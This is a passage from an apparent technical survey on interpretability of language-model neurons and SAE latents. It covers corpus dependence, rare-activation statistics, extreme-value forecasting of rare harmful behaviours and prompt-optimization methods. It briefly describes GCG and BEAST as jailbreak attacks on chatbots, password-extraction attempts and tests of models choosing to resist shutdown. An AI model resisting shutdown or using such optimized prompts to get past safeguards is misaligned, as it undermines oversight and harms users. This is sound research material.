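A better test gives the latent the same content in a different form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Serbian readers use both scripts, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content instead of spelling or language. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on the Serbian version.

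These latents often missed the Serbian sentences, up to four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase, and the gap was larger in later layers. The labels did not indicate this. Part of the gap arises because Karne selected latents that were active on English and Russian, which favours those languages, and Karne treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The test also used only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids the selection problem, and the effect there was much smaller, with at most 1.35 times as many misses in Cyrillic as in Latin.

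Karne also found that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared, on average, 39% of the latents active on either one, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Many latents evidently do follow meaning across languages, at least in part. But a reader can't tell which ones from their labels, because the labels are written from top examples that may be mostly English.

Other studies have found similar limits. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and inactive on French text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, then tested them on question sets from other domains. The latents transferred inconsistently. An explanation like "answerable questions" could therefore be accurate for the question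 set it was based on and wrong for another.

### The corpus that trained the SAE

Changing the search corpus tests latents that an SAE already has, and the SAE's training text affects which latents those are. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, but one used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

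They compared the SAEs on the refusal direction, which governs whether the model refuses a request. To compute it, they used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, subtracting the average residual stream vector at the last token of the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They then tried to reconstruct this direction from a few latents of each SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

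The closest latents also had different meanings. The one from the chat SAE was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The one from the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers interpreted it as a coarser latent for any reference to harm. They explain the difference by noting that the Pile contains plenty of harmful text but few harmful requests, so using one of an SAE's limited number of latents for such requests brings little benefit.

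*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes the same argument about medicine. It trained SAEs on medical text and found their latents more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose set of SAEs. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a remedy that takes less compute, in which further training on a domain adds latents that a general SAE lacks. It interpreted the new latents from their top examples in domain-specific corpora, so searching other text might still change those interpretations.

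Before blaming the training corpus for a difference between two SAEs, a researcher needs to know how much they would differ if trained on the same corpus. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per corpus for each model, so their main comparison has no such control. Two facts make it less likely that chance alone explains their result. Their SAEs were of the ReLU type, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than a newer design. And when they trained two more SAEs on vectors from the base model (Qwen without chat training), the one trained on conversations still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the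 Pile. All of this concerns one small model, however, and two or three random starts per corpus would have settled the matter.

The wording of an explanation can help identify latents that depend on the random start of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared stable latents, which tend to reappear in new training runs, with unstable ones, which don't. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A rare latent that seems to respond to words containing particular letters may therefore be a product of one training run.

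For rare mechanisms, the corpus an SAE was trained on can matter more than the corpus being searched. An SAE trained only on web text may have no latent for something the model does only in long agent transcripts, and searching those transcripts with the same SAE would not add one. The researcher would have to train an SAE on text closer to the transcripts or define a direction from contrasting prompts, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal.

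### Running the check

A researcher should search several unlike corpora and keep a separate list of activating passages for each. Web text, source code, novels, chat logs and text in a second language make a better set than the Pile and C4, which are too similar to provide much of a test. Each list should include the unit's density and highest activation in that corpus. A theme that appears only at a tenth of the unit's usual peak is weaker evidence of its meaning than one that appears at full strength.

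The same pass can provide a baseline. For a neuron, the researcher draws random vectors of the same length as the model's vectors and lists their top examples. A random vector has no natural "off" state, so for a latent the researcher should also set a threshold that makes each random direction active on the same share of tokens as the latent. A reader then judges the lists without knowing whether each came from the unit, a random direction or random passages. In the BERT experiment, the neurons' themes did not stand out from those of random directions. If a latent's theme is no clearer than those of random directions, it probably comes from the way similar texts cluster.

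An explanation that passes should then predict activations in text of a kind the explainer never saw. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score on corpus $j$ of an explanation written from corpus $i$, with separate passages for writing and testing. The loss from changing corpus is

$$\Delta_{ij}=S_{jj}-S_{ij}.$$

A large loss means that corpus $j$ contains behaviour the explanation from corpus $i$ missed. Van der Ben and colleagues measured only the $S_{jj}$ terms, so they did not test whether an explanation transfers. Their redraws do give an idea of how large $\Delta_{ij}$ must be to exceed the noise. A researcher should repeat both scores with several draws and compare the averages.

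The choice of negative examples also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each explanation on articles that the explainer did not see, and adds up to 50 passages on which the latent is inactive but a latent with a similar direction is active. With only random passages as negatives, "web development" might score well as an explanation for a latent that responds only to the programming language Dart, but other programming text would show that the explanation is too broad. The paper also has two language models write explanations and test each other's. Using separate articles guards against explanations that fit only the examples shown, but it is a weaker test than using a different kind of corpus.

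Plain accuracy is a poor score for rare units. If a unit is active in one passage out of 1,000, an explanation that matches nothing at all is 99.9% accurate. A better choice is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage matching the explanation activates the unit more than a random passage that doesn't match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on its error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

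$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test passages and $\rho$ is the share that match. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, a test set that is half matches needs about 3,000 passages. If matches make up one passage in 1,000, it needs about 740,000. Adding matching passages on purpose is therefore far cheaper than testing on raw text, and it doesn't distort the AUROC as long as the added passages are typical of their kind.

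The score should also penalize explanations that omit much of what activates the unit, a mistake that a narrow corpus produces. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests scores by starting with a correct concept and either removing half of its positive labels or adding enough false ones to double their number. A useful score falls in both cases. An explanation drawn from one corpus is most at risk of resembling the concept with missing labels, because it can be right about everything it covers and still be incomplete. A score based only on whether matching passages activate the unit would not penalize that omission.

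Yan and colleagues also resample the test data many times and report a set of candidate concepts, rather than a single one, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right concept. They tested the method on vision models. It accounts for chance variation within a dataset, but resampling can't add contexts the dataset lacks, such as browser cookies in a corpus of recipes.

### One broad concept or several meanings

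Suppose the cookie latent has a clear theme in both the recipes and the privacy policies. It might have two meanings, or it might respond to the word "cookie", which each corpus uses in only one sense. To distinguish these, a researcher could test new passages about biscuits and about tracking users, neither containing the word, and a story about a dog called Cookie. The latent responds to the word if only the story activates it, and has two meanings if both of the other passages activate it and the story doesn't.

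The same approach works for other units. The researcher writes down the narrowest description that covers all the lists, finds text that fits the description but resembles none of the examples, and checks whether the unit activates. A unit that represents one broad concept should activate on much of this text, while a polysemantic unit should activate mainly on text close to the original themes. For neuron 221, it is hard to think of a description that covers song meanings, dated events and things in pockets without covering most of English, which is evidence that the neuron has several meanings.

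Retraining the SAE gives less decisive evidence. The training method in *MetaSAEs* separated the two kinds of cookie into two latents, which suggests that the kinds were distinct. But SAEs also split single concepts. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of latents that divide one concept with no clear boundary, for instance with each latent responding to an arbitrary half of mathematical vocabulary.

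A list may also be confusing simply because the explanation is bad. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps researchers separate latents whose examples have no coherent pattern from those whose explanations missed a shared context, such as a topic or tone, or a shared surface form, such as a prefix. The tool collects explanations from three language models and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. But if all three models get examples from the same corpus, their explanations can agree and still be too narrow, so each model should get examples from several corpora.

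When a unit doesn't activate in a corpus, the researcher needs to check whether the corpus contains anything that fits the explanation. If it contains matching text, the explanation is too broad, as with Karne's latents and Serbian. Otherwise, the corpus hasn't tested the explanation, as will often happen with rare units.

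## Working out how much text is enough

A search that finds no activations still puts an upper limit on how common they are in that kind of text. The limit depends on the number of tokens searched and on whether activations cluster in a few documents. If the researcher records how close the unit came to activating, the highest values give some idea of whether searching more text would help.

### The chance of a miss

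Suppose a unit has density $p$, and that each token activates it with probability $p$ whatever the other tokens do. One token leaves the unit inactive with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ tokens of a corpus do so with probability

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN},$$

where $pN$ is the expected number of activations. Take 500 million tokens, the amount of the Pile that Thompson and colleagues searched. A unit with density $10^{-8}$ should activate about five times, and the chance of missing it is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. At $10^{-9}$ the chance of a miss is 61%. At $10^{-10}$ the expected number of activations is 0.05 and the chance of a miss is 95%.

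The same formula gives an upper bound on the density when a search finds nothing. Setting $e^{-pN}=0.05$ gives $pN=\ln 20\approx 3$, so the bound is $3/N$, known as the rule of three. If the density were higher than that, the search would have found an activation at least 95% of the time. For 500 million tokens, the bound is $6\times10^{-9}$. An empty search can't distinguish between densities far below the bound. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that $n$ samples almost always give a count of zero when the probability is well below $1/n$, whether it is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

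The bound applies to one unit at a time. If an SAE had 131,000 latents with five expected activations each, about 880 of them would not activate at all during the search. To be 95% confident that none of the latents that never activated exceeds the bound, a researcher has to replace the 3 with $\ln(131{,}000/0.05)$, or about 15. Explaining a unit also takes more text than detecting it. To be 95% sure of at least ten activations, a researcher needs enough text for about 16 expected activations instead of 3, which means 1.6 billion tokens at a density of $10^{-8}$.

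For SAE latents, the training method can suggest how much text to search. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, and gives it extra updates to revive it. The paper treats $10^{-7}$ as roughly the minimum density, though it notes that lower densities are possible. It measured densities on 15 million tokens, where a latent at that minimum would have a 22% chance of never activating. Thirty million tokens would satisfy the rule of three, reducing that chance to about 5%. Neurons, arbitrary directions and planted mechanisms have no such minimum.

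### Activations that come in clusters

Tokens in real text are not independent. A latent for a rare disease may activate dozens of times in an article about the disease and never in the next 100,000 articles. Let $m$ be the average number of activations in a document that has at least one. The expected number of active documents is then $pN/m$, and if the documents are independent of each other, the chance of a miss is

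$$e^{-pN/m}.$$

A unit with density $10^{-8}$ is expected to activate five times in 500 million tokens. But if the activations come 20 to a document, the expected number of active documents is 0.25, and the chance of finding no activations rises from 0.7% to 78%. The bound also rises, to $3m/N$, or $1.2\times10^{-7}$, where $m$ is the number of activations per active document and $N$ is the number of tokens.

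The table applies both formulas to searches described earlier.

| Search | Tokens | Bound if nothing is found, independent tokens | Chance of missing density $10^{-8}$, independent tokens | The same chance with 20 activations per active document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope | 3.1 million | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 97% | 99.8% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 90% | 99.5% |
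| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope 2, base model | 101 million | $3\times10^{-8}$ | 36% | 95% |
| Thompson and colleagues | 500 million | $6\times10^{-9}$ | 0.7% | 78% |

The figure of 20 is an illustration, but there is direct evidence of some clustering. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens an SAE latent stays active for. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, which keeps the number of activations but destroys their order, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. A few latents had average runs of tens of tokens.

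On their own, runs of 1.8 tokens would raise the chance of a miss from 0.7% to about 6%. The effect of whole documents could be much larger, because one document can contain many separate runs. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied only the 1,000 most active latents in each layer, since rarer ones had too few runs for a stable average. Their results show that the independence assumption is wrong, but they don't provide a value of $m$ for a rare latent.

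Because a unit's activations may cluster within documents, a researcher can count documents instead of tokens. If 500 million tokens come from 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, a search that finds no activations limits the share of documents that activate the unit to $3/500{,}000$, or six in a million, however many activations each of those documents contains. Duplicates should count as one document.

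Taking less text from each document can also help. With one 250-token piece from each of two million documents, the search covers the same 500 million tokens but four times as many documents. In the example above, the expected number of active documents rises from 0.25 to 1, and the chance of a miss falls from 78% to about 37% if the activations are spread throughout each document. If they form a single run of 20 tokens, most pieces from active documents won't contain it, and the gain largely disappears. Short pieces also suit only units that respond to local patterns.

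### What the bound allows in deployment

A unit with a density of $6\times10^{-9}$ can still activate often in deployment, because deployed models process so much text. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put usage at billions of queries a day. At one billion queries of 1,000 tokens each, a model processes $10^{12}$ tokens a day, and a unit at the bound would activate 6,000 times a day. If activations cluster, with 20 per active document, the looser bound of $1.2\times10^{-7}$ allows 120,000 activations a day, still in 6,000 queries.

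Lowering the bound to one activation a day would require searching $3\times10^{12}$ tokens. For a model with 2 billion parameters, that would take one chip about 1,400 days at the speed assumed earlier. The search would still bound the density only in text like the corpus.

Researchers who test for harmful behaviour have the same difficulty. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events too unlikely to appear in testing will occur often enough to matter once the public uses a model. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts, loses resolution when events are rare enough. A larger sample lowers the frequency at which this happens but does not eliminate the problem.

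### How the highest value grows

Even when a search finds no text that activates a latent, it can show whether the latent nearly activated or never came close. The SAE computes a number for each latent at every token before setting low values to zero, and researchers can record that number.

Let $S(t)$ be the share of tokens on which the value exceeds $t$. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that none of $N$ independent tokens exceeds $t$ is about $e^{-N S(t)}$. This chance is close to 1 when $S(t)$ is much smaller than $1/N$ and close to 0 when it is much larger. The highest value is therefore usually near the level $u_N$ at which

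$$S(u_N)=\frac1N,$$

which one token in $N$ exceeds. How fast $u_N$ grows depends on the shape of the upper tail.

| Upper tail | Typical highest value among $N$ tokens | Effect of searching ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $S(t)=e^{-t/\beta}$ | $\beta\ln N$ | Adds $2.3\beta$ every time |
| Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ | Roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean | Adds less each time; $0.39\sigma$ from $10^8$ to $10^9$ tokens |
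| Power law, $S(t)=(t/c)^{-\alpha}$ | $cN^{1/\alpha}$ | Multiplies the highest value by $10^{1/\alpha}$ |
| Bounded | Close to the ceiling | Adds almost nothing once near the ceiling |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, explains why a few distributions describe the maxima of so many others. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution converges to a limiting distribution, that limit must be one of three types. Exponential and Gaussian tails lead to the Gumbel distribution, power laws to the Fréchet, and tails with an upper limit, such as the uniform distribution's, to the reverse Weibull.

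The choice of tail can matter a great deal. To compare synthesis with random sampling, Thompson and colleagues estimated that it takes around a trillion draws from a Gaussian to get one 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. The correct figure for a value that far above the mean is about $3\times10^{13}$, some thirty times more. A trillion draws reach only about 7 standard deviations.

The Gaussian assumption is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The mean and standard deviation were estimated from 1,024 random prompts. The highest of 1,024 Gaussian draws is typically only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the sample provides little evidence about the tail at 7.5. If the values followed an exponential distribution instead, about 5,000 draws would be enough to expect one that high.

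### Forecasting from the ten highest values

Most of the values are little help in predicting the tail, so a better forecast uses only the highest ones. Jones and colleagues developed such a method to predict rare behaviours of language models. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions. Researchers can therefore rank queries by risk even when no response in the test was harmful.

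They convert each probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which is $-2.6$ for one in a million and $0.4$ for one in two. If the highest scores behave as the Gumbel case predicts, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is nearly a straight line in the upper tail:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Replacing $S$ with $1/n$ and solving for the score gives the level that one query in $n$ exceeds,

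$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},$$

which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries. Their reason for expecting a straight line is partly an analogy. In training, a model's loss falls predictably with more computation, and they suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a form of optimization. The general theorem about maxima provides further support, since many distributions lead to a Gumbel.

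They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within one order of magnitude of the true highest probability in 86% of cases. Over all the misuse settings, some of which used only 100 evaluation queries, it did so in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

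Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and 34% of the misuse forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and measured the probability that a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts in that experiment were too low 24% of the time for single questions and about 22% for groups of questions.

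Another of their tests is closer to the problem of a silent unit. They chose a threshold that almost no query in the evaluation set exceeded and forecast what share of all queries would exceed it. For misuse, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of six or seven), compared with 3 to 4 orders of magnitude for the normal-distribution method.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used extreme value theory to predict the worst of a set of unseen queries and found the approximation reliable. Its test was easier, though, because it used 30% of its 7,725 queries to predict the worst of the other 70%, an extrapolation of little more than a factor of two.

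### Applying the forecast to a unit

All these results concern behaviours. The method might also work on a unit's value before thresholding, but published studies that try this are hard to find. The closest evidence is discouraging. Wu and Hilton fitted a Gaussian to differences between a model's output scores and extrapolated from it, but their estimates were barely better than a constant guess. However, they used the whole distribution, not just the tail.

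In principle, a researcher can estimate how much text is needed by recording the unit's highest value in each document and fitting a line to the ten highest of these values. Using one value per document also deals with clustering. Suppose that the highest value in 500,000 documents is 3, the threshold is 4, and the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in text. Reaching the threshold should then take about 100 times as many documents, or 50 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per document.

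That answer is very uncertain. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, ten values determine its slope only to within about a third. A rise of 0.67 per tenfold increase in text would mean searching 30 times as much text, while a rise of 0.33 would mean searching 1,000 times as much. The estimate can still show that doubling the corpus again is unlikely to help, but it can't determine precisely how much text to search.

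The method also tends to forecast scores that are too high, and so to underestimate how much text a search for a unit will need. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the highest scores in a sample are, on average, rarer than the ranks assigned by the fit imply. A forecast from ten scores is therefore too high on average when the tail is a straight line, which helps explain why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

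### When extrapolation fails

The line can describe only the mechanism that produced the values used to fit it. Suppose a unit's values on ordinary text are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit activates above 10. Extrapolation gives a density of about $10^{-23}$, so no amount of text would seem to be enough. If a trigger found in one document in a billion raises the value to 15, the estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the ordinary values give no sign of the error. The three-digit codes that De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted could work this way. The "example" neuron is a milder case, because the unrelated text that activates it below 5 is little help in predicting how often phrases such as "for example" will push it higher.

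Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation deliberately by training an agent to cross a small grid where only about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these hard layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. When both happen, the forecast is based only on easy layouts, but the worst result in deployment comes from a hard one.

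Forecasts could also be far too low with real prompts. One test used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment size, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the model's worst size. These figures come from small evaluation sets and deliberately chosen worst cases, so they don't represent typical errors.

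More data can reverse the direction of the error. For a related score for harmful words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000, when the deployment sets were ten times the size of the evaluation sets. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores have a ceiling, so a straight line extends to values the model can never produce. They could not confirm this for every score.

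A researcher can check for a curved tail by fitting the line to a tenth of the corpus and comparing its forecast with the highest value in the rest. This is worth doing before any extrapolation, but it can't detect a trigger that isn't in the corpus.

A change in the type of text causes a similar failure. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a model had to keep a password secret. The squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the evaluation set contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and the deployment set contained the rest.

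They also prove that two distributions can be similar overall and still differ greatly in their tails. They start with two identical distributions and add to one of them a group of extreme values that makes up only $2/N$ of it. As $N$ grows, two standard measures of the difference between the distributions shrink toward zero, yet the value that one draw in $N$ exceeds can differ by any chosen amount. A corpus could therefore closely match deployment text in vocabulary, topics and average activations and still lack the few documents that activate a unit.

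A useful guarantee requires a limit on how much more common any kind of text is in deployment than in the corpus. If no text is more than 100 times as common, the unit's density in deployment is at most 100 times its density in the corpus. The bound from 500 million independent tokens then rises from $6\times10^{-9}$ to $6\times10^{-7}$. No such factor exists for text that the corpus lacks.

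## Synthesizing inputs that activate a unit

The gradual adjustments that work for pixels don't work for tokens, and most methods of synthesizing text are ways around that problem.

### Why text is harder than images

A language model first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a learned vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The later steps are all continuous, so a researcher can optimize embeddings much as Erhan and colleagues optimized pixels. The optimized vectors are hard to turn back into tokens, because the embeddings of real tokens occupy only scattered points in the space of possible vectors and the optimizer rarely finishes near one.

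In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly optimized vectors and real words activate BERT's neurons. For each of 924 neurons, they optimized one vector between the markers that open and close an input, then tried every entry in BERT's vocabulary in the same position. The optimized vectors reached an average activation of 42.5. The best real words averaged 1.28, or 3% as much.

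Rounding an optimized vector to the nearest word can't activate a neuron more than the most activating word does, and it usually activates it less. The two words were the same for only 0.3% of the neurons. The nearest word's cosine similarity to the optimized vector (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.124, which is lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are a poor guide to what a neuron encodes because they use so little of the neuron's potential. This is debatable, since BERT normally receives only the embeddings of real tokens, and activations that no token can produce may reveal little about how it processes text. The study also used single-word inputs, and phrases might have activated the neurons more. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) likewise warns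 against rounding to the nearest token, and attributes the poor results partly to polysemanticity.

### Early attempts

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to keep the optimizer close to real words. At each position, their input was a weighted average of all the word embeddings. An optimizer left to itself may settle on a blend of many words, so they used a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

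$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log q+g}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $q$ holds the current weights of all the words, $g$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. A high temperature spreads the weight over many words, and gradually lowering it concentrates almost all the weight on one. On a small model trained on image captions, the resulting five-word inputs activated neurons more than the best five-word sequences in the corpus. For a neuron that predicts "race", corpus search returned only sequences about horse racing, while the optimized input also mentioned motorcycles.

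The same technique worked poorly on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, and often ended with a lower activation than they started with. In one case, "hands" was the most activating word for a position, but its weight was low early on, so the optimization eliminated it as the temperature fell. That left only three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but words with similar embeddings did not, so gradient ascent was unlikely to find it.

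Bäuerle and Wexler had more success recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one. This may be because a layer provides hundreds of numbers to match, while a single neuron provides only one.

### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, works only with real tokens. It uses the gradient, the slope of the activation, just to pick which tokens to try.

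If $E_v$ is the embedding of the current token at position $j$ and $E_w$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in activation is

$$\hat{\Delta}_j(w)=\nabla_j a\cdot(E_w-E_v),$$

where $\nabla_j a$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass through the model provides this estimate for every token at every position. In a ten-token prompt for Gemma 2, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, that covers 2.56 million possible swaps. Each round then has four steps:

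1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradients.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each of which replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate, measure the actual activation, and keep the best one.

The last step is essential because the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a unit's activation depends on two numbers, $x$ and $y$, in the embedding of the prompt's last token:

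$$a=4+2x-x^2+3y^2.$$

The current token is "the", at $x=0$ and $y=0$, so the activation is 4. The slope there is 2 in the $x$ direction and 0 in the $y$ direction.

| Replacement | $x$, $y$ | Estimated change | Actual change | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sample" | 3, 0 | +6 | −3 | 1 |
| "case" | 1, 0 | +2 | +1 | 5 |
| "example" | 0.5, 1 | +1 | +3.75 | 7.75 |

The swap with the best estimate is the only one that lowers the activation. The estimate assumes that the slope at "the" stays constant, but the activation peaks at $x=1$ and then falls. It also misses the gain from a larger $y$, because the slope in that direction is zero at the starting point. If GCG tries all three swaps, it will choose "example". If it tries only the two with the best estimates, it will choose "case", where both slopes are zero, so the gradient could not guide the next round.

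Inactive SAE latents cause a similar problem. The ReLU sets their activation to zero, so small changes to the input don't affect it and the gradient is zero. The optimizer therefore needs a value that still varies when the latent is off. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used the dot product of the residual stream vector and the latent's direction.

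### Keeping the text readable

GCG usually produces a mixture of scripts, punctuation and word fragments. To avoid this, Thompson and colleagues built their fluency penalty into an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t)=a(t)-\lambda\,H(t),$$

where $a(t)$ is the unit's activation on prompt $t$, $H(t)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fluency penalty. The right strength differs from unit to unit and is hard to guess in advance, so EPO keeps a population of prompts and uses a range of strengths at once.

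Three prompts from one run on a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B show the penalty's effect. The last three columns give each prompt's score, calculated from the published activations and perplexities.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" | −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | **−37.5** |
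| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | **−1.60** | −58.4 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | **5.51** | −5.25 | −112.9 |

Each strength yields a different prompt, so a run produces a series of prompts ranging from readable and weakly activating to unreadable and strongly activating.

Thompson and colleagues start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, the algorithm generates 32 variants of each prompt by GCG's method, with shortlists of 512 tokens. For each strength, it then keeps the variant with the best score. The same variant can be kept for several strengths, and forbidding this made the results much worse. In their experience, shorter shortlists made the search converge faster but produced considerably less fluent prompts.

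EPO restarts every 30 rounds to escape dead ends. It picks a penalty strength at random, keeps only the prompt that scores best at that strength, and rebuilds the population from it. The results are worse immediately after a restart but usually better within ten rounds. But a restart explores less widely than a random start would, because the new population descends from a prompt the run has already found.

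Swapping one token at a time also makes some fluent prompts hard to reach. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may produce nonsense without raising the activation, so the algorithm never makes the second replacement. Shabalin and colleagues therefore sometimes replace several tokens at once or move a token to a different position. They also draw replacements from the tokens the model predicts, and they ignore the gradient a fifth of the time.

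The penalty also favoured prompts that began with fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", because Gemma gives these fragments a high probability at the very start of a text. Placing the usual opening of a chat message before the prompt solved this problem.

After a run produces a prompt, the researcher still has to find out which parts of it affect the unit's activation. Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements at each position and record how the activation changes. If every replacement causes a large drop, the unit depends on that exact token. If only some do, the unit probably responds to a broader class of tokens.

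### Beam search and ADAPT

Beam search doesn't use gradients, so it needs no backward passes. It maintains a set of prompts, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the extensions that activate the unit most. *BEAST*, an attack on chatbots published in 2024, works this way, and Cardoso and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents. Because the model predicts the new tokens, the text tends to be more natural than GCG's.

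Beam search is limited because it can add tokens only at the end. Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token, and they give the hypothetical example of a latent that responds only to "foo". Beam search would produce "foo foo foo", although a single "foo" with different words before it might be a better prompt. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, GCG did better than beam search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and each method succeeded on many latents where the other failed.

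ADAPT combines beam search with token swaps. The beam search starts from 5,000 single tokens and can insert tokens in the middle of the prompt, which reduces the dependence on a lucky starting point. ADAPT then runs 25 rounds of swaps, choosing at random in each round between gradient-guided replacements and replacements the model predicts, so that misleading gradients do less damage.

ADAPT also divides its prompts into three groups. Each group always keeps two prompts, and the remaining places go to the prompts that improve most. This addresses a weakness of EPO, whose population can quickly fill with minor variations of a single prompt.

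ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 latents, than EPO on 79%, and than beam search on 84%. However, the settings favoured some methods more than others.

| Method and study | Prompt length (tokens) | Rounds | Prompts kept per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues | 10 | 25, after beam search | 10 |
| GCG, Cardoso and colleagues | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Beam search, Cardoso and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 128 |
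| EPO, Cardoso and colleagues | 8 to 15 | 50 | 6 |
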